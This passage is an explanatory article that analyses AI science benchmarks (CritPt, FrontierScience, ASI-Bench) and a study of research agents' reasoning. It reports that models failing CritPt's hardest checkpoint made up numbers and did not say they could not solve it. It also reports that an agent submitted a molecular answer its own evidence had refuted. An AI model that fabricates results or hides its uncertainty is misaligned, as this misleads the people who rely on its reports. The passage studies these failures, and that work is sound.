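$$F_{\text{physical}} = \left(1 - \tfrac{12}{15}p\right)^2$$

If each gate fails 1% of the time, the state is correct about 98.4% of the time.

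Checkpoint 2 uses the same circuit but discards runs that fail a check. The 12 harmful errors fall into three types of four errors each. Damage to only one pair always fails a check, and so do two errors of different types. But if both pairs suffer the same type of error, the run passes. The chance of a particular type on one pair is 4*p*/15, so the chance of a match is 3 × (4*p*/15)², or 16*p*²/75. A run therefore passes if both pairs survive or if their errors match, and only the matching errors give a wrong result:

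$$F_{\text{logical}} = 1 - \frac{\tfrac{16}{75}p^2}{\left(1-\tfrac{4}{5}p\right)^2 + \tfrac{16}{75}p^2}$$

At a 1% gate error rate, the share of wrong results falls from about 1.6% to 0.002%, but 1.6% of the runs have to be discarded.

Checkpoint 3 is the full challenge question, word for word. It has a different circuit with five noisy gates and an extra qubit that serves as another alarm. Each gate has 16 possible outcomes (15 errors or none), so there are 16⁵, or about a million, combinations. An error at an early gate can spread through the later ones, so the solver must follow each combination to the end of the circuit and classify it as detected, harmless or harmful. The answer is a ratio of two long polynomials in *p*. When *p* is small, the chance of a wrong result is roughly 0.64*p*².

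A solver can test a candidate formula without redoing the count. With no noise, *F* must be 1. There can't be a term proportional to *p*, because this circuit detects every harmful error that a single gate can cause. If *p* is 15/16, all 16 outcomes of each gate are equally likely, and the output is pure noise. Two qubits have four possible states, so *F* should then be 1/4, which is what the official formula gives.

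GPT-5 without tools solved the first two checkpoints in all five attempts and the third in none. With a tool for running code, it solved the full challenge in four of five attempts. Without the tool, it evidently had the right method but failed when there were too many cases to count by hand. OpenAI's older o3 solved checkpoint 1 in all five attempts, checkpoint 2 in two and checkpoint 3 in none. If only the full challenge had been scored, both models would have received zero without tools.

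The expert who reviewed the attempts at checkpoint 3 found that the failing models made up numbers. None of them reported being unable to solve the problem.

### What the gap between checkpoints and challenges means

Across the whole test, GPT-5 solved 4.0% of the full challenges and 14.4% of the checkpoints without tools, and 9.4% and 18.7%, respectively, with code. The 4.0% figure is from the team's detailed results; the team's summary gives 5.7%.

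In the published example, the last checkpoint is the whole challenge, and the other two are about a simpler circuit. If other challenges follow the same pattern, the checkpoint score is higher largely because it includes easier questions, and less because joining steps together is difficult.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of earlier mistakes. The team ran the checkpoints in order, once with the model relying on its own earlier answers and once with the expert's correct answer supplied after each checkpoint. Correct answers raised GPT-5's score from 14.4% to 20.5%. The supplied answers can't help on a challenge's first checkpoint, so the whole gain came from the other 117 of the 187 test checkpoints, where it averaged about 10 percentage points. Some of this gain may have come from correct answers hinting at what the next answer looks like.

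So earlier mistakes carry forward. But GPT-5 failed nearly 80% of its attempts at checkpoints even when given the correct earlier answers, which means most of the difficulty was in the individual checkpoints.

### The arithmetic of long chains

When the steps of a long problem are independent, a small improvement per step can greatly increase the chance of solving the whole problem. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of getting all twenty steps of a problem right from 36% to about 82%. A 50% chance requires a success rate of about 96.6% per step.

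Agents that can find and repair their mistakes do better than this. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, checks each step, catches 80% of its errors and redoes those steps once. Its success rate per step becomes

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.988$$

and twenty steps now succeed about 79% of the time. This assumes that the check never rejects a correct step and that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first.

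The second assumption often fails because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Hugging Face, an AI company, ran Gemini 3 Flash 40 times on the quantum example without any help. Two runs were right, and most of the others gave the same wrong answer, *F* = 1. A majority vote would have made that answer look reliable. A simple check would have caught the error, since a noisy circuit can't be right every time. Another run produced a formula that gives *F* = 25 when there is no noise, which is impossible for a probability.

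The chain formula also doesn't account for how much problems differ. GPT-5's 4.0% corresponds to 14 correct runs out of 350. Eight to ten of those came from two challenges, each of which it solved in at least four of five runs. If it had the same 4% chance on every challenge, it would almost never solve one that consistently. The score mostly reflects which few problems GPT-5 could solve, and is a poor measure of its chance of making an error at any given step.

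### Gains from models and gains from harnesses

Scores for models without a harness have risen a lot on the original 70 problems. GPT-5 scored 4.0%, and The Decoder later reported 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in an independent evaluation. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 30.6%. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* leaderboard with 35.7%.

Hugging Face's harness, physics-intern, splits the work among nine roles, all played by the same model. One role plans, another does derivations, another writes and runs code, and a reviewer tries to refute each result before the others can build on it. A critic looks over the whole project from time to time and can send it back to the planning stage. With this harness, Gemini 3 Flash solved the quantum example in 20 runs out of 20. The gains on the full test were also large:

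| Model | Alone | With physics-intern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% |

Hugging Face credits the division of labour and the constant reviewing. That may be right, but physics-intern can also run code, and the comparison scores come from models without a harness. At launch, a code tool alone more than doubled GPT-5's score and was enough to solve the quantum example most of the time. Comparing physics-intern with the same model with only a code tool would help show what the reviewing adds.

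Hugging Face also called 31.4% a new record, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro's 30.6%. With 70 problems, that lead is about half a problem. The gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own is almost ten problems, which is much more convincing.

Scores on CritPt are still far below those on some very hard mathematics tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems with known answers. Hugging Face attributes the gap to how little feedback a model gets in theoretical physics. There is usually no experiment to run during a derivation, and physicists' arguments are rarely formal enough for a proof checker.

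The test itself may also be part of the explanation. CritPt's makers have since released a second version that corrects errors, typos and questions that left out necessary information. Models taking it can run code in a simple harness without internet access. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a "hard subset" of 40 problems, which leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If each of the seven solved all 30, each would have scored at least 43% on the new version, well above the best score on the old one. Some of the original difficulty therefore probably came from faulty questions or the lack of a code tool. Because the new version changed both, it's unclear from the scores which mattered more.

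### FrontierScience: points instead of a single answer

FrontierScience, which OpenAI released in December 2025, covers physics, chemistry and biology in two tracks. For the Olympiad track, 42 former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote questions with short answers, such as a number, a formula or a phrase (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026). For the Research track, 45 scientists wrote parts of research problems, each of which should take someone with PhD-level training at least three to five hours. The public set has 100 Olympiad questions and 60 Research questions, and OpenAI holds back several hundred more to help detect contamination.

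Each Research question comes with a rubric worth 10 points. A judge model, GPT-5, adds up the points, and an answer with at least 7 counts as correct. Many points are for intermediate steps. In a question about waves in a plasma, for example, an answer earns one point for limiting the analysis to the first two harmonics and another for finding the general relation between the waves' frequency and wavelength.

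OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) shows part of a graded answer to a question about what happens when chemists change certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel phthalocyanine, a compound from a family of dyes. The answer got full marks for explaining why the traditional way of making these dyes gives chemists little control. It got half marks on three items because it described the right kinds of measurement but didn't connect them to particular numbers of electrons. It got no marks for the new way of making the compound or for how the compound reacts. The total is 2.5 points out of 6, so even full marks on the remaining 4 would bring the answer to only 6.5 out of 10, which is a fail.

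A rubric like this shows where an answer went wrong, much as CritPt's checkpoints do. It also rewards answers that cover the points the expert had in mind. One item requires an explanation of how the size of a positive ion affects the reaction. The question doesn't mention this effect, so a chemist could write a sound analysis and still leave it out.

Partial credit can greatly change scores. If a model had a 70% chance of getting each of ten independent, one-point steps right, it would get all ten right only 3% of the time but at least seven right 65% of the time. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierScience's Research track and 4.0% on CritPt, but this difference is weak evidence of which benchmark has the harder science.

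At launch, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on Olympiad. On Research, the older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 and beat GPT-5.1, which came out between them. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer raised its Olympiad score from 67.5% to 77% and its Research score from 18% to 25%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the launch scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

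The gap between the two tracks is also hard to interpret. The Research questions are more open-ended, but they also require more specialist knowledge and are graded differently. Question writers discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's models answered well, which lowered the scores on both tracks, probably more for OpenAI's models than for others. Wang and colleagues report that the judge model's marks were close to those of human graders. But no scientists took the test, so it's unclear how often an expert from a neighbouring field would reach 7 points.

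### What the question already settles

CritPt and FrontierScience test whether a model can reason correctly through a long problem. The solver has to find a method, which in the quantum example includes realising that a computer should do the counting. But the setup specifies the circuit, the checks and how errors occur. A physicist starting this project would have had to choose all three and decide whether the circuit was worth studying. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in FrontierScience, which involves little generation of new ideas and no laboratory work.

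Neither benchmark asks the solver to collect data. The quantum challenge assumes that a faulty gate produces all 15 errors equally often, but on a real machine some errors are usually more common. A physicist would measure the actual error rates before relying on the formula, whereas a model can get full marks on this challenge even if its formula predicts the wrong fidelity for real machines.

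## ASI-Bench: the same project with less and less guidance

Test makers can also keep a problem fixed and change only how much guidance the agent gets. ASI-Bench, which a team based mainly at Tsinghua University released in August 2026, does this with 60 research projects in 11 fields, including mathematics, astronomy, medicine and robotics. (The name refers to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond human abilities.) Each project comes in four versions:

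| Level | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| B1 | The goal, the data and the full method, step by step |
| B2 | The goal, the data and the name or general type of the method |
| B3 | The goal and the data |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information |

The data, the required outputs and the scoring stay the same at every level, whereas EarthLink's levels change the subject along with the guidance.

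Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *ASI-BENCH* that they started with more than 1,300 research ideas and kept 60. The work took over 31,000 hours, or more than 500 for each project they kept. Apex Intelligence, a company that builds its own AI research system, hosts the benchmark's code, so it has a stake in how people use the results. The company's system isn't in the paper's results table.

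### One project at four levels

The paper shows all four versions of one project. The agent gets snapshots of a pattern that changes over time on a flat rectangle and must forecast the pattern at a later time. It must also submit working code, charts and measurements of the pattern.

At B1, the task text includes the equation behind the pattern. It's a version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which physicists use to describe flame fronts, among other things. To solve it, the agent breaks the pattern down into ripples of different widths and directions. A small ripple grows or shrinks at the rate

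$$L = -\alpha + k_x^2 + \mu k_y^2 - \nu k_x^4 - 2\gamma k_x^2 k_y^2 - \delta k_y^4$$

Here *kₓ* and *k_y* measure how closely spaced the ripple's waves are in each direction, and the Greek letters are fixed coefficients. The ripple grows if *L* is positive and shrinks if it's negative. Another part of the equation, with three more coefficients, describes how the ripples affect one another.

Suppose *α* is 0.1, *ν* is 1 and the ripple varies only in the *x* direction. A wide ripple with *kₓ* = 0.7 has *L* = 0.15, so it grows by about 16% per unit of time. A narrow one with *kₓ* = 10 has *L* = −9,900 and disappears almost at once. A simple solver that moves forward in small steps becomes unstable unless each step is shorter than 2/9,900, or about 0.0002 units of time. Mathematicians call an equation like this stiff, because the solver needs about 5,000 steps to cover one unit of time, during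 which the visible pattern hardly changes.

The B1 text describes a solver called ETDRK4 that avoids this problem. It multiplies each ripple by *e*^(*L*Δ*t*), which gives the exact growth or decay over a step of any length Δ*t*. It then estimates four times per step how the ripples affect one another. The text gives the formulas almost as code, so the agent mainly has to turn them into a working program.

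B2 no longer gives the equation or the solver formulas. The agent learns that the equation contains fourth derivatives and weak damping, that the pattern behaves differently in the two directions, and that the interaction between ripples has a "conservation-type structure". The text recommends breaking the pattern into ripples and lists three suitable types of solver. A data file still contains the coefficients, but under neutral names, so the agent must work out where each one belongs.

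At B3, the agent gets only the goal, the data files and a few rules, such as a ban on infinite values in the forecast. It has to find the equation and a way to solve it on its own.

B4 adds descriptions of other equations that produce patterns, notes such as "maybe it is phase-field or Cahn-Hilliard?", and chatter about sport and semiconductor markets. The distractions are fairly easy to spot, because B4 labels the other equations "unrelated" and includes an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. Its list of possible solvers also includes exponential integrators and pseudospectral methods, the two main components of the B1 solver. This hints at the intended method, although the team's rules for new projects forbid B4 from revealing it.

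### How the scoring works

Each project has a script that must generate the same reference result every time. The agent's files must first pass validity checks, called gates. Separate scorers then mark the required outputs, and the project's score is a weighted total.

*PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reused 40 of the projects, reports that the weights and gates differ from project to project, that output files must have exactly the right names and locations, and that some projects use a judge model.

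Because agents get partial credit, as on FrontierScience, an average score of 27 doesn't mean that they completed 27% of the projects.

### What the agents scored

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each a model paired with a harness and sometimes a particular reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score at its "ultra" setting, which lets it reason for longer than "xhigh".

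| Configuration | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 | 26.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra), Codex | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 | 50.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh), Codex | 62.75 | 42.96 | 40.86 | 40.74 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 | 42.39 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), Codex | 57.57 | 35.28 | 29.29 | 30.46 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiMo Code | 27.73 | 11.33 | 11.50 | 14.11 |

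About 90% of the average fall in score from B1 to B3 comes at the first step, when the agent loses the detailed instructions. Removing the name of the method as well lowers the average score by only another 2.5 points. In relative terms, the average score drops by 43% at the first step and by another 9% at the second.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at ultra scored almost the same at B1, but Sol was 11 points ahead at B3. A test that gave them the full method would have shown almost no difference.

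Extra reasoning raised Sol's B3 score by almost 11 points and its B1 score by 9. Zhou and colleagues treat the B3 increase as a gain in scientific autonomy, but longer reasoning seems to have helped with the work in general, and only slightly more when the agent had to find its own method.

How many points a model loses also depends on its starting score. MiMo V2.5 Pro lost 16 points from B1 to B3, compared with 20 for Sol at ultra, because it started with a lower score. But it kept only 41% of its B1 score, while Sol kept 72% and Opus 5 kept 56%.

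Even when given the full method, the average agent lost about half of the available points, twice the total drop from B1 to B3. These losses must come from something other than missing guidance, such as coding errors, missing files or problems with the scoring.

The agents used the most tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) at B2, with 6.9 million per project, compared with 4.4 million at B1 and about 5.4 million at B3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming a method, as B2 does, commits the agent to a direction but leaves it to reconstruct the missing details. At B3, the agent is free to choose a method it finds easier.

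### Gaps and run-to-run variation

Zhou and colleagues ran every configuration three times except Claude Opus 5, which they ran once. Sol at ultra's score fell by an average of 22.2 points from B1 to B2, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. Scores fell at this step for all 18 configurations, by 13 to 28 points, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

The smaller differences are less certain. Sol at ultra scored 2 points higher at B3 than at B2, but its scores varied between runs by 2.3 points at B2 and 3.7 at B3. There is no good reason to think it did better without the name of the method. Opus 5's half-point lead at B1 is also too small to mean anything, especially for a single run.

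Of the 18 configurations, 15 scored lower at B3 than at B2, so the average fall of 2.5 points is probably real for these projects. The fall was larger for GPT-5.5, which lost 6 points, and for Kimi K3, which lost 7.5 with Claude Code and 5.9 with Kimi Code. Knowing the type of method was fairly useful to these models.

B4 doesn't appear to be harder than B3, since ten configurations scored slightly higher at B4 and eight slightly lower. This is only weak evidence that agents resist distraction in real research, where misleading information doesn't come with a warning to ignore it and may come from a colleague the agent has reason to trust.

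### Is turning a method into a procedure the bottleneck?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with turning a known method into a complete procedure, and much less with choosing the method. The averages fit this explanation. Naming the method at B2 did not help much, though it should have if choosing a method were the main difficulty.

But in the pattern project, B2 removes the equation as well as the procedure. The interaction part of this equation multiplies slopes of the pattern together and then takes second derivatives of the result. The more familiar version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation leaves out those second derivatives. An agent that recognised the family of equations and wrote down the familiar version would get a bad forecast even if its code were perfect.

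An agent can find the equation from the snapshots by estimating how fast the pattern is changing at each point, calculating candidate terms at the same points, and looking for the combination of terms that best fits the rates of change. If the fitted coefficients match the unlabelled numbers in the data file, the agent has probably found the right equation. It has to find the equation at B2 and B3, but not at B1.

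Another explanation for the scores is that they may fall a lot from B1 to B2 because the agent is no longer given the equation, and only a little from B2 to B3 because it has to find the equation at both levels. B2 also leaves some choice of method, since it lists three types of solver. The levels in this project therefore don't isolate the step from method to procedure, though the other 59 projects may separate these changes more cleanly.

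A breakdown of the agents' failures partly supports this explanation. According to *AI能否独立开展科研？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, 62% of failures involved scientific decisions and about 26% were purely numerical. If the main problem were writing the solver, the numerical share would probably be higher. But the scientific decisions include modelling, choosing a method and judging whether a result is robust, so the 62% doesn't measure how often agents picked the wrong method.

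Two extra versions of each project would help settle this, one with the equation but no solver and one with the solver but no equation. If agents did almost as well with only the equation as they do at B1, modelling would be the main bottleneck. If they still did badly, Zhou and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

### Does B1 bring agents closer to the reference answer?

B1 also specifies parameter choices. In many analyses, two scientists can make different but equally reasonable choices and get different numbers. An agent that follows the choices used to produce the reference result will get a closer match, even if its science is no better.

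The pattern project could have this problem too. Equations in this family are often chaotic, so small differences between two solutions grow over time. Suppose they grow exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Over 100 units, they grow by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Two solutions that start one part in a million apart end up about 2% apart. If they start one part in a thousand apart, the final patterns may have almost nothing in common.

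If the reference script uses the B1 solver, an agent that copies the solver will make nearly the same small errors and stay close to the reference. An agent with a different but equally accurate solver may drift away from the reference. The choice of solver would hardly change the pattern's overall statistics, such as how much of it consists of wide or narrow ripples, so the effect on the score depends on the forecast's weight and how much error its scorer allows.

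The team took some precautions against unfair scoring. According to the B2 text, ETDRK4 and its relatives aren't the only reasonable solvers. Reviewers also looked for mismatches between each project's goal and its scoring. 机器之心 reports that at least two people other than the author reviewed each project in the first round. However, 18 of the 23 reviewers had written projects for the benchmark, so few were outsiders. A stronger check would be to have experts solve the projects at B3 with their own methods and see whether they score well.

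*CompMat-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in computational materials science, deals with part of this problem. It also has versions of its tasks with full and reduced guidance, but the reduced version removes only method guidance that the grader doesn't check, so an agent can't lose points for failing to guess a required method. However, many tasks have no such guidance to remove. The two versions are identical in 42 of the 94 tasks, and in another 18 the reduced version leaves out only explanations or hints. In the remaining 34, it leaves out explicit instructions about the method or how to carry it out.

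### Newer models and other kinds of work

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after the August results. Wu and colleagues tested both on 40 ASI-Bench projects, but with a different setup. The agent got the B3 text, while a second copy of the model played a researcher who knew the B2 guidance and could offer it as advice. This makes the task easier than B3 if the agent asks good questions and the researcher gives useful answers. The overall scores are also averages across ASI-Bench and four other benchmarks, so they don't show how much the newer models have improved at B3.

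Agents may depend less on guidance in other kinds of research. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), agents use a robot to carry out laboratory tasks. GPT-6 Astra got a handout explaining the method for five of these tasks. It succeeded every time on one and failed every time on the other four. Some of the agents' mistakes were basic, such as reading a pointer before the tray had come to rest or misreading an ammeter by a factor of ten.

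The agents succeeded in 96 to 100% of runs when they received the correct instrument readings but no method, compared with 0 to 48% on the same tasks when they had to take the readings themselves. Collecting the data was the main difficulty in these tasks. ASI-Bench doesn't test data collection because its agents get their data in ready-made files.

### What a fixed project adds

Using the same project at every level makes comparisons much more precise. Suppose scores typically vary by 30 points from one project to another. If B1 and B3 used different groups of 60 projects drawn from the same source, their averages could easily differ by 11 points by chance. With six projects per group, the difference could reach 34 points.

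Much of this variation cancels out when both levels use the same projects, because a hard project tends to score low at both B1 and B3. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.8, the 11-point margin for 60 projects shrinks to about 5. A fall of 24 points is then very unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of projects. The 2.5-point gap between B2 and B3 is within the margin for a single configuration, so it might be larger or disappear on another set of 60 projects.

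Because the project stays the same, the fall from B1 to B3 can't be due to a harder subject, messier data or a stricter scorer. The team changed only the guidance. The remaining problem is that guidance has several parts, and B2 removes more than one at a time.

The way the team selected projects may have made the fall in scores larger. Anyone who contributes a new project must run it at all four levels and report the scores before review, partly to find leaks. For the first 60 projects, reviewers also studied what the agents did at each level. A high B3 score may mean that the task text reveals too much or that the agent is good at this type of project. If reviewers revised projects in both cases until the score fell, the remaining projects would depend on guidance more than research usually does.

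### Why B3 is not an open problem

B3 is only semi-open. The project's author has chosen the data and has a reference result, so the agent can be fairly sure that a solution exists and that the files contain what it needs.

Zhou and colleagues treat choosing a method at B3 as a test of innovation. In the pattern project, however, an agent can get a high score by identifying a known type of equation and using a standard solver, which takes scientific skill but needn't produce anything new. An agent that found a better model than the author's also couldn't show it, because the scorers compare its work with the reference. REE, by contrast, measures agents against an expert solution that they can beat.

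In the pattern project, even the coefficients are in the data file, so the agent knows roughly how many terms to look for and can check its equation against them. A physicist with only photographs of a real pattern would not have those coefficients. They might try dozens of equations and find that none fit, without knowing whether the problem was the equations or the photographs.

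## Right answers and scientific reasoning: a study of 25,000 agent runs

ASI-Bench compares an agent's files with a reference result, so an agent can get the same score whether it tested its ideas or guessed. In April 2026, Kevin Jablonka, N. M. Anoop Krishnan and their colleagues published a study that graded the answers and examined how the agents reached them. They built Corral, a software framework for testing research agents, and ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. They concluded that agents produce results without reasoning scientifically.

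### Kinds of reasoning and scope

The tasks differ in scope, meaning how large or complex the problem is, and in which of three kinds of reasoning they require.

**Carrying out a workflow.** This group covers four areas. In one, the agent operates a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. At scope 1, the task text specifies all the scan settings. At scope 4, it gives only the goal, and the agent must choose where to scan and work out a mathematical relationship from the images. The agent also loses an image-optimisation tool at the higher scopes, so the scopes differ in tools as well as guidance.

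**Planning under constraints** covers only one area, retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to chemicals a laboratory can buy. The simplest targets take one reaction. The hardest take up to five, and the whole route must cost no more than $9,999.

**Testing rival hypotheses.** The agent identifies the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule, or the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. In the ion task, scope determines the number of candidates, with three to five at scope 1 and 15 or more at scope 3.

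### Separating logic from knowledge

The circuit tasks require very little knowledge of physics. The agent can measure the resistance between any two points, and it has tools that apply the standard formulas. The hard part is deciding which circuit the readings support.

Suppose a circuit connects three points, A, B and C. It could be a chain, with 10 ohms between A and B and another 10 between B and C. Or it could be a triangle with 15 ohms on each side. A chain would give a reading of 10 ohms between A and B. In a triangle, the current can take the direct path of 15 ohms or the longer path of 30, which gives

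$$R_{AB} = \frac{15 \times 30}{15 + 30} = 10$$

The two circuits also give the same reading between B and C. Only a measurement between A and C can distinguish them, because the chain gives 20 ohms and the triangle 10. An agent that stops after two readings may think it has confirmed the chain, but the triangle fits both readings just as well. The real tasks have from 6 to more than 13 resistors.

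The team also gave the models multiple-choice questions that tested knowledge and reasoning separately. On circuits, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 74% of the knowledge questions right but only 40% of the reasoning questions, and it solved none of the hidden circuits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% on knowledge and 70% on reasoning, and it solved 73% of the circuits. GPT-4o therefore probably failed mainly because of weak reasoning.

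### Success rates

The third model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Each model worked with two simple harnesses. One, called ReAct, makes the model write down its thoughts before each action, and the other just lets it call tools. These are Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rates, averaged over both harnesses:

| Kind of reasoning | Area | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 4 |
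|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Modelling molecules on a surface | 100% | – | – | – |
| Workflow | Atomic force microscope | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Workflow | Predicting properties with machine learning | 87% | – | – | – |
| Workflow | Molecular simulation | 67% | 65% | – | – |
| Planning | Retrosynthesis | 86% | 48% | 38% | – |
| Rival hypotheses | Hidden circuits | 73% | – | – | – |
| Rival hypotheses | Ions in a solution | 58% | 34% | 25% | – |
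| Rival hypotheses | Structure of a molecule | 34% | 31% | – | – |

At scope 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 88% on workflows, 86% on planning and 55% on rival hypotheses. GPT-4o averaged 52%, 80% and 3%, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 33%, 41% and 18%. All three models did worst on rival hypotheses, but GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on planning than on workflows.

Scope can matter more than the kind of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on the microscope tasks, which are supposed to be workflow tasks. But there is only one microscope task at each scope, so a single awkward task could be responsible. Scope also means something different in each area, so there's no reason to expect scope 2 in retrosynthesis to be as hard as scope 2 in molecular simulation.

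The kind of reasoning also varies with the subject, so low scores on molecular structures could partly reflect how hard the spectra are to interpret. The circuit tasks are better evidence of a problem with logic, but there are only six of them.

### How much depends on the model

According to the study's abstract, the choice of model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. The detailed results put the model's share at 45.2% (range 41.4 to 48.8%), so the abstract seems to give the lower bound. Most of the rest comes from the area and scope (32.5%) and from differences between individual tasks (20.7%).

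The harness figure is easy to misread because it compares only two basic harnesses. The team deliberately left out more elaborate ones, such as those in which several agents divide the work. One such multi-agent harness, from Hugging Face, more than doubled one model's score on CritPt.

Even the choice between the two basic harnesses had a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B. Its success rate at modelling molecules on a surface was 0% with ReAct and 100% with tool calling. On the easiest retrosynthesis tasks, it rose from 5% to 78%. Formatting errors probably explain much of this gap, since 41% of the model's runs contained malformed responses. None of the eight statistical models the team compared allowed the harness's effect to differ between AI models, so the 1.5% is an average effect that doesn't show these cases.

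### How the team coded the reasoning

To study the process, the team used records of ReAct runs, which contain the model's written thoughts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and commitments in each record and linked them, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts. The team then searched these networks for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

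Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 coded runs and made untested claims in 53%. They changed their hypothesis because of evidence against it in 26% of the runs. They rarely checked one hypothesis with several independent tests.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. A simulation of that ester showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real measurement of the unknown molecule showed three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and still submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

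The 68% figure may overstate the problem, because a run counts if the agent ignores even one result. If an agent had a 95% chance of using each result, 64% of its runs with twenty results would still count. The coding rules also label every tool output as evidence, whether or not it matters, so an unused list of files could count as ignored evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful model, ignored evidence in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. One likely reason is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more tool calls and so had more results to ignore. This makes the measure a poor way to rank models.

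The ideal for the 26% figure isn't 100%, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to drop it. A better measure would be how often agents revised a hypothesis after finding evidence against it. The supplement also gives conflicting figures for how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a refuted hypothesis, with 41% of runs in its table and 4% in the accompanying text.

The study also has no human comparison. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which codes the steps of agents' investigations in a similar way, cites earlier research showing that people also tend to interpret data as confirming what they already believe. Without records of chemists doing the same tasks, it's hard to know how far the agents fall short.

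### Does the record show how the agent reasoned?

A model's written thoughts may not match the process that produced its answer. According to Science News, research by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others has shown that models can write correct steps and reach a wrong answer, or the reverse, and that models trained on nonsense steps can still get answers right. The record of an agent's reasoning may also be incomplete. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a harness that makes agents log each hypothesis and the evidence behind every change of belief. With an ordinary planning agent, it was difficult to trace which evidence had changed a belief.

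In one experiment that didn't depend on interpreting the written thoughts, the team started new runs with steps copied from an earlier successful run. On workflow tasks, one or two copied steps were enough to improve the success rate. For retrosynthesis, ions and molecular structures, it improved only when the agent received almost the entire run. So the agents' difficulties on these tasks were real and continued well beyond the first few steps. But the experiment doesn't show that ignoring evidence caused them, because a nearly complete run may contain most of the answer.

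The coding may also contain mistakes. In the team's check, experts who reviewed 25 of the records agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. But they mainly judged whether the existing labels and links were correct, while "ignored evidence" and "untested claim" both depend on links that are missing. The model had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of. It also read the records in windows of 20 messages, and agents wrote an average of 39 messages per run on the ion tasks. If an agent used an early result much later, the model could easily have missed the link. Both problems would make the agents' reasoning look worse than it was.

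An agent can also get a sound result without forming and testing hypotheses, since a standard procedure is often enough for a workflow task. Jablonka thinks scientists usually can't trust a result unless they trust the process behind it. According to the study, if an agent ignored contrary evidence, nobody knows whether its method will work on the next problem.

*Position*, a 2026 conference paper, provides some direct evidence for this concern. It describes a coding agent's attempts to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other models, the result looked right but rested on incorrect reasoning that failed when the conditions changed. A grader who looked only at the result would have missed this. The process matters less when someone can check the result independently, as with a computer-checked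 proof, which is correct however the agent found it.

### Newer models on related tasks

The three models in the April study are now old. Science News says it is not yet known how reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, would do on these tasks. However, GPT-OSS-120B is already one. There is no known re-run of the original tasks with newer models, but two studies from November 2026 test similar skills.

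*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, on simulated networks of 20 invented genes. Each network had a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The models could run experiments, then had to name the fault and find a way to restore the network's healthy behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty but scored 55% on diagnosis. A model can restore a network without identifying the fault because changing a different gene can compensate for it.

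Gogleva and colleagues had built the networks, so they could calculate which experiments would separate the true fault from its rivals. This let them determine what evidence the agents had seen without interpreting the agents' written thoughts. Where the available experiments could rule out a rival, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

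Further tests showed that the models had trouble working out what each possible fault predicted. When they were given the full record of an investigation, two possible faults and the results that each fault predicted, they picked the right fault 88 to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, they were right only 51 to 74% of the time. In the circuit example, this is like having the reading between A and C but failing to work out that a chain should give 20 ohms and a triangle 10.

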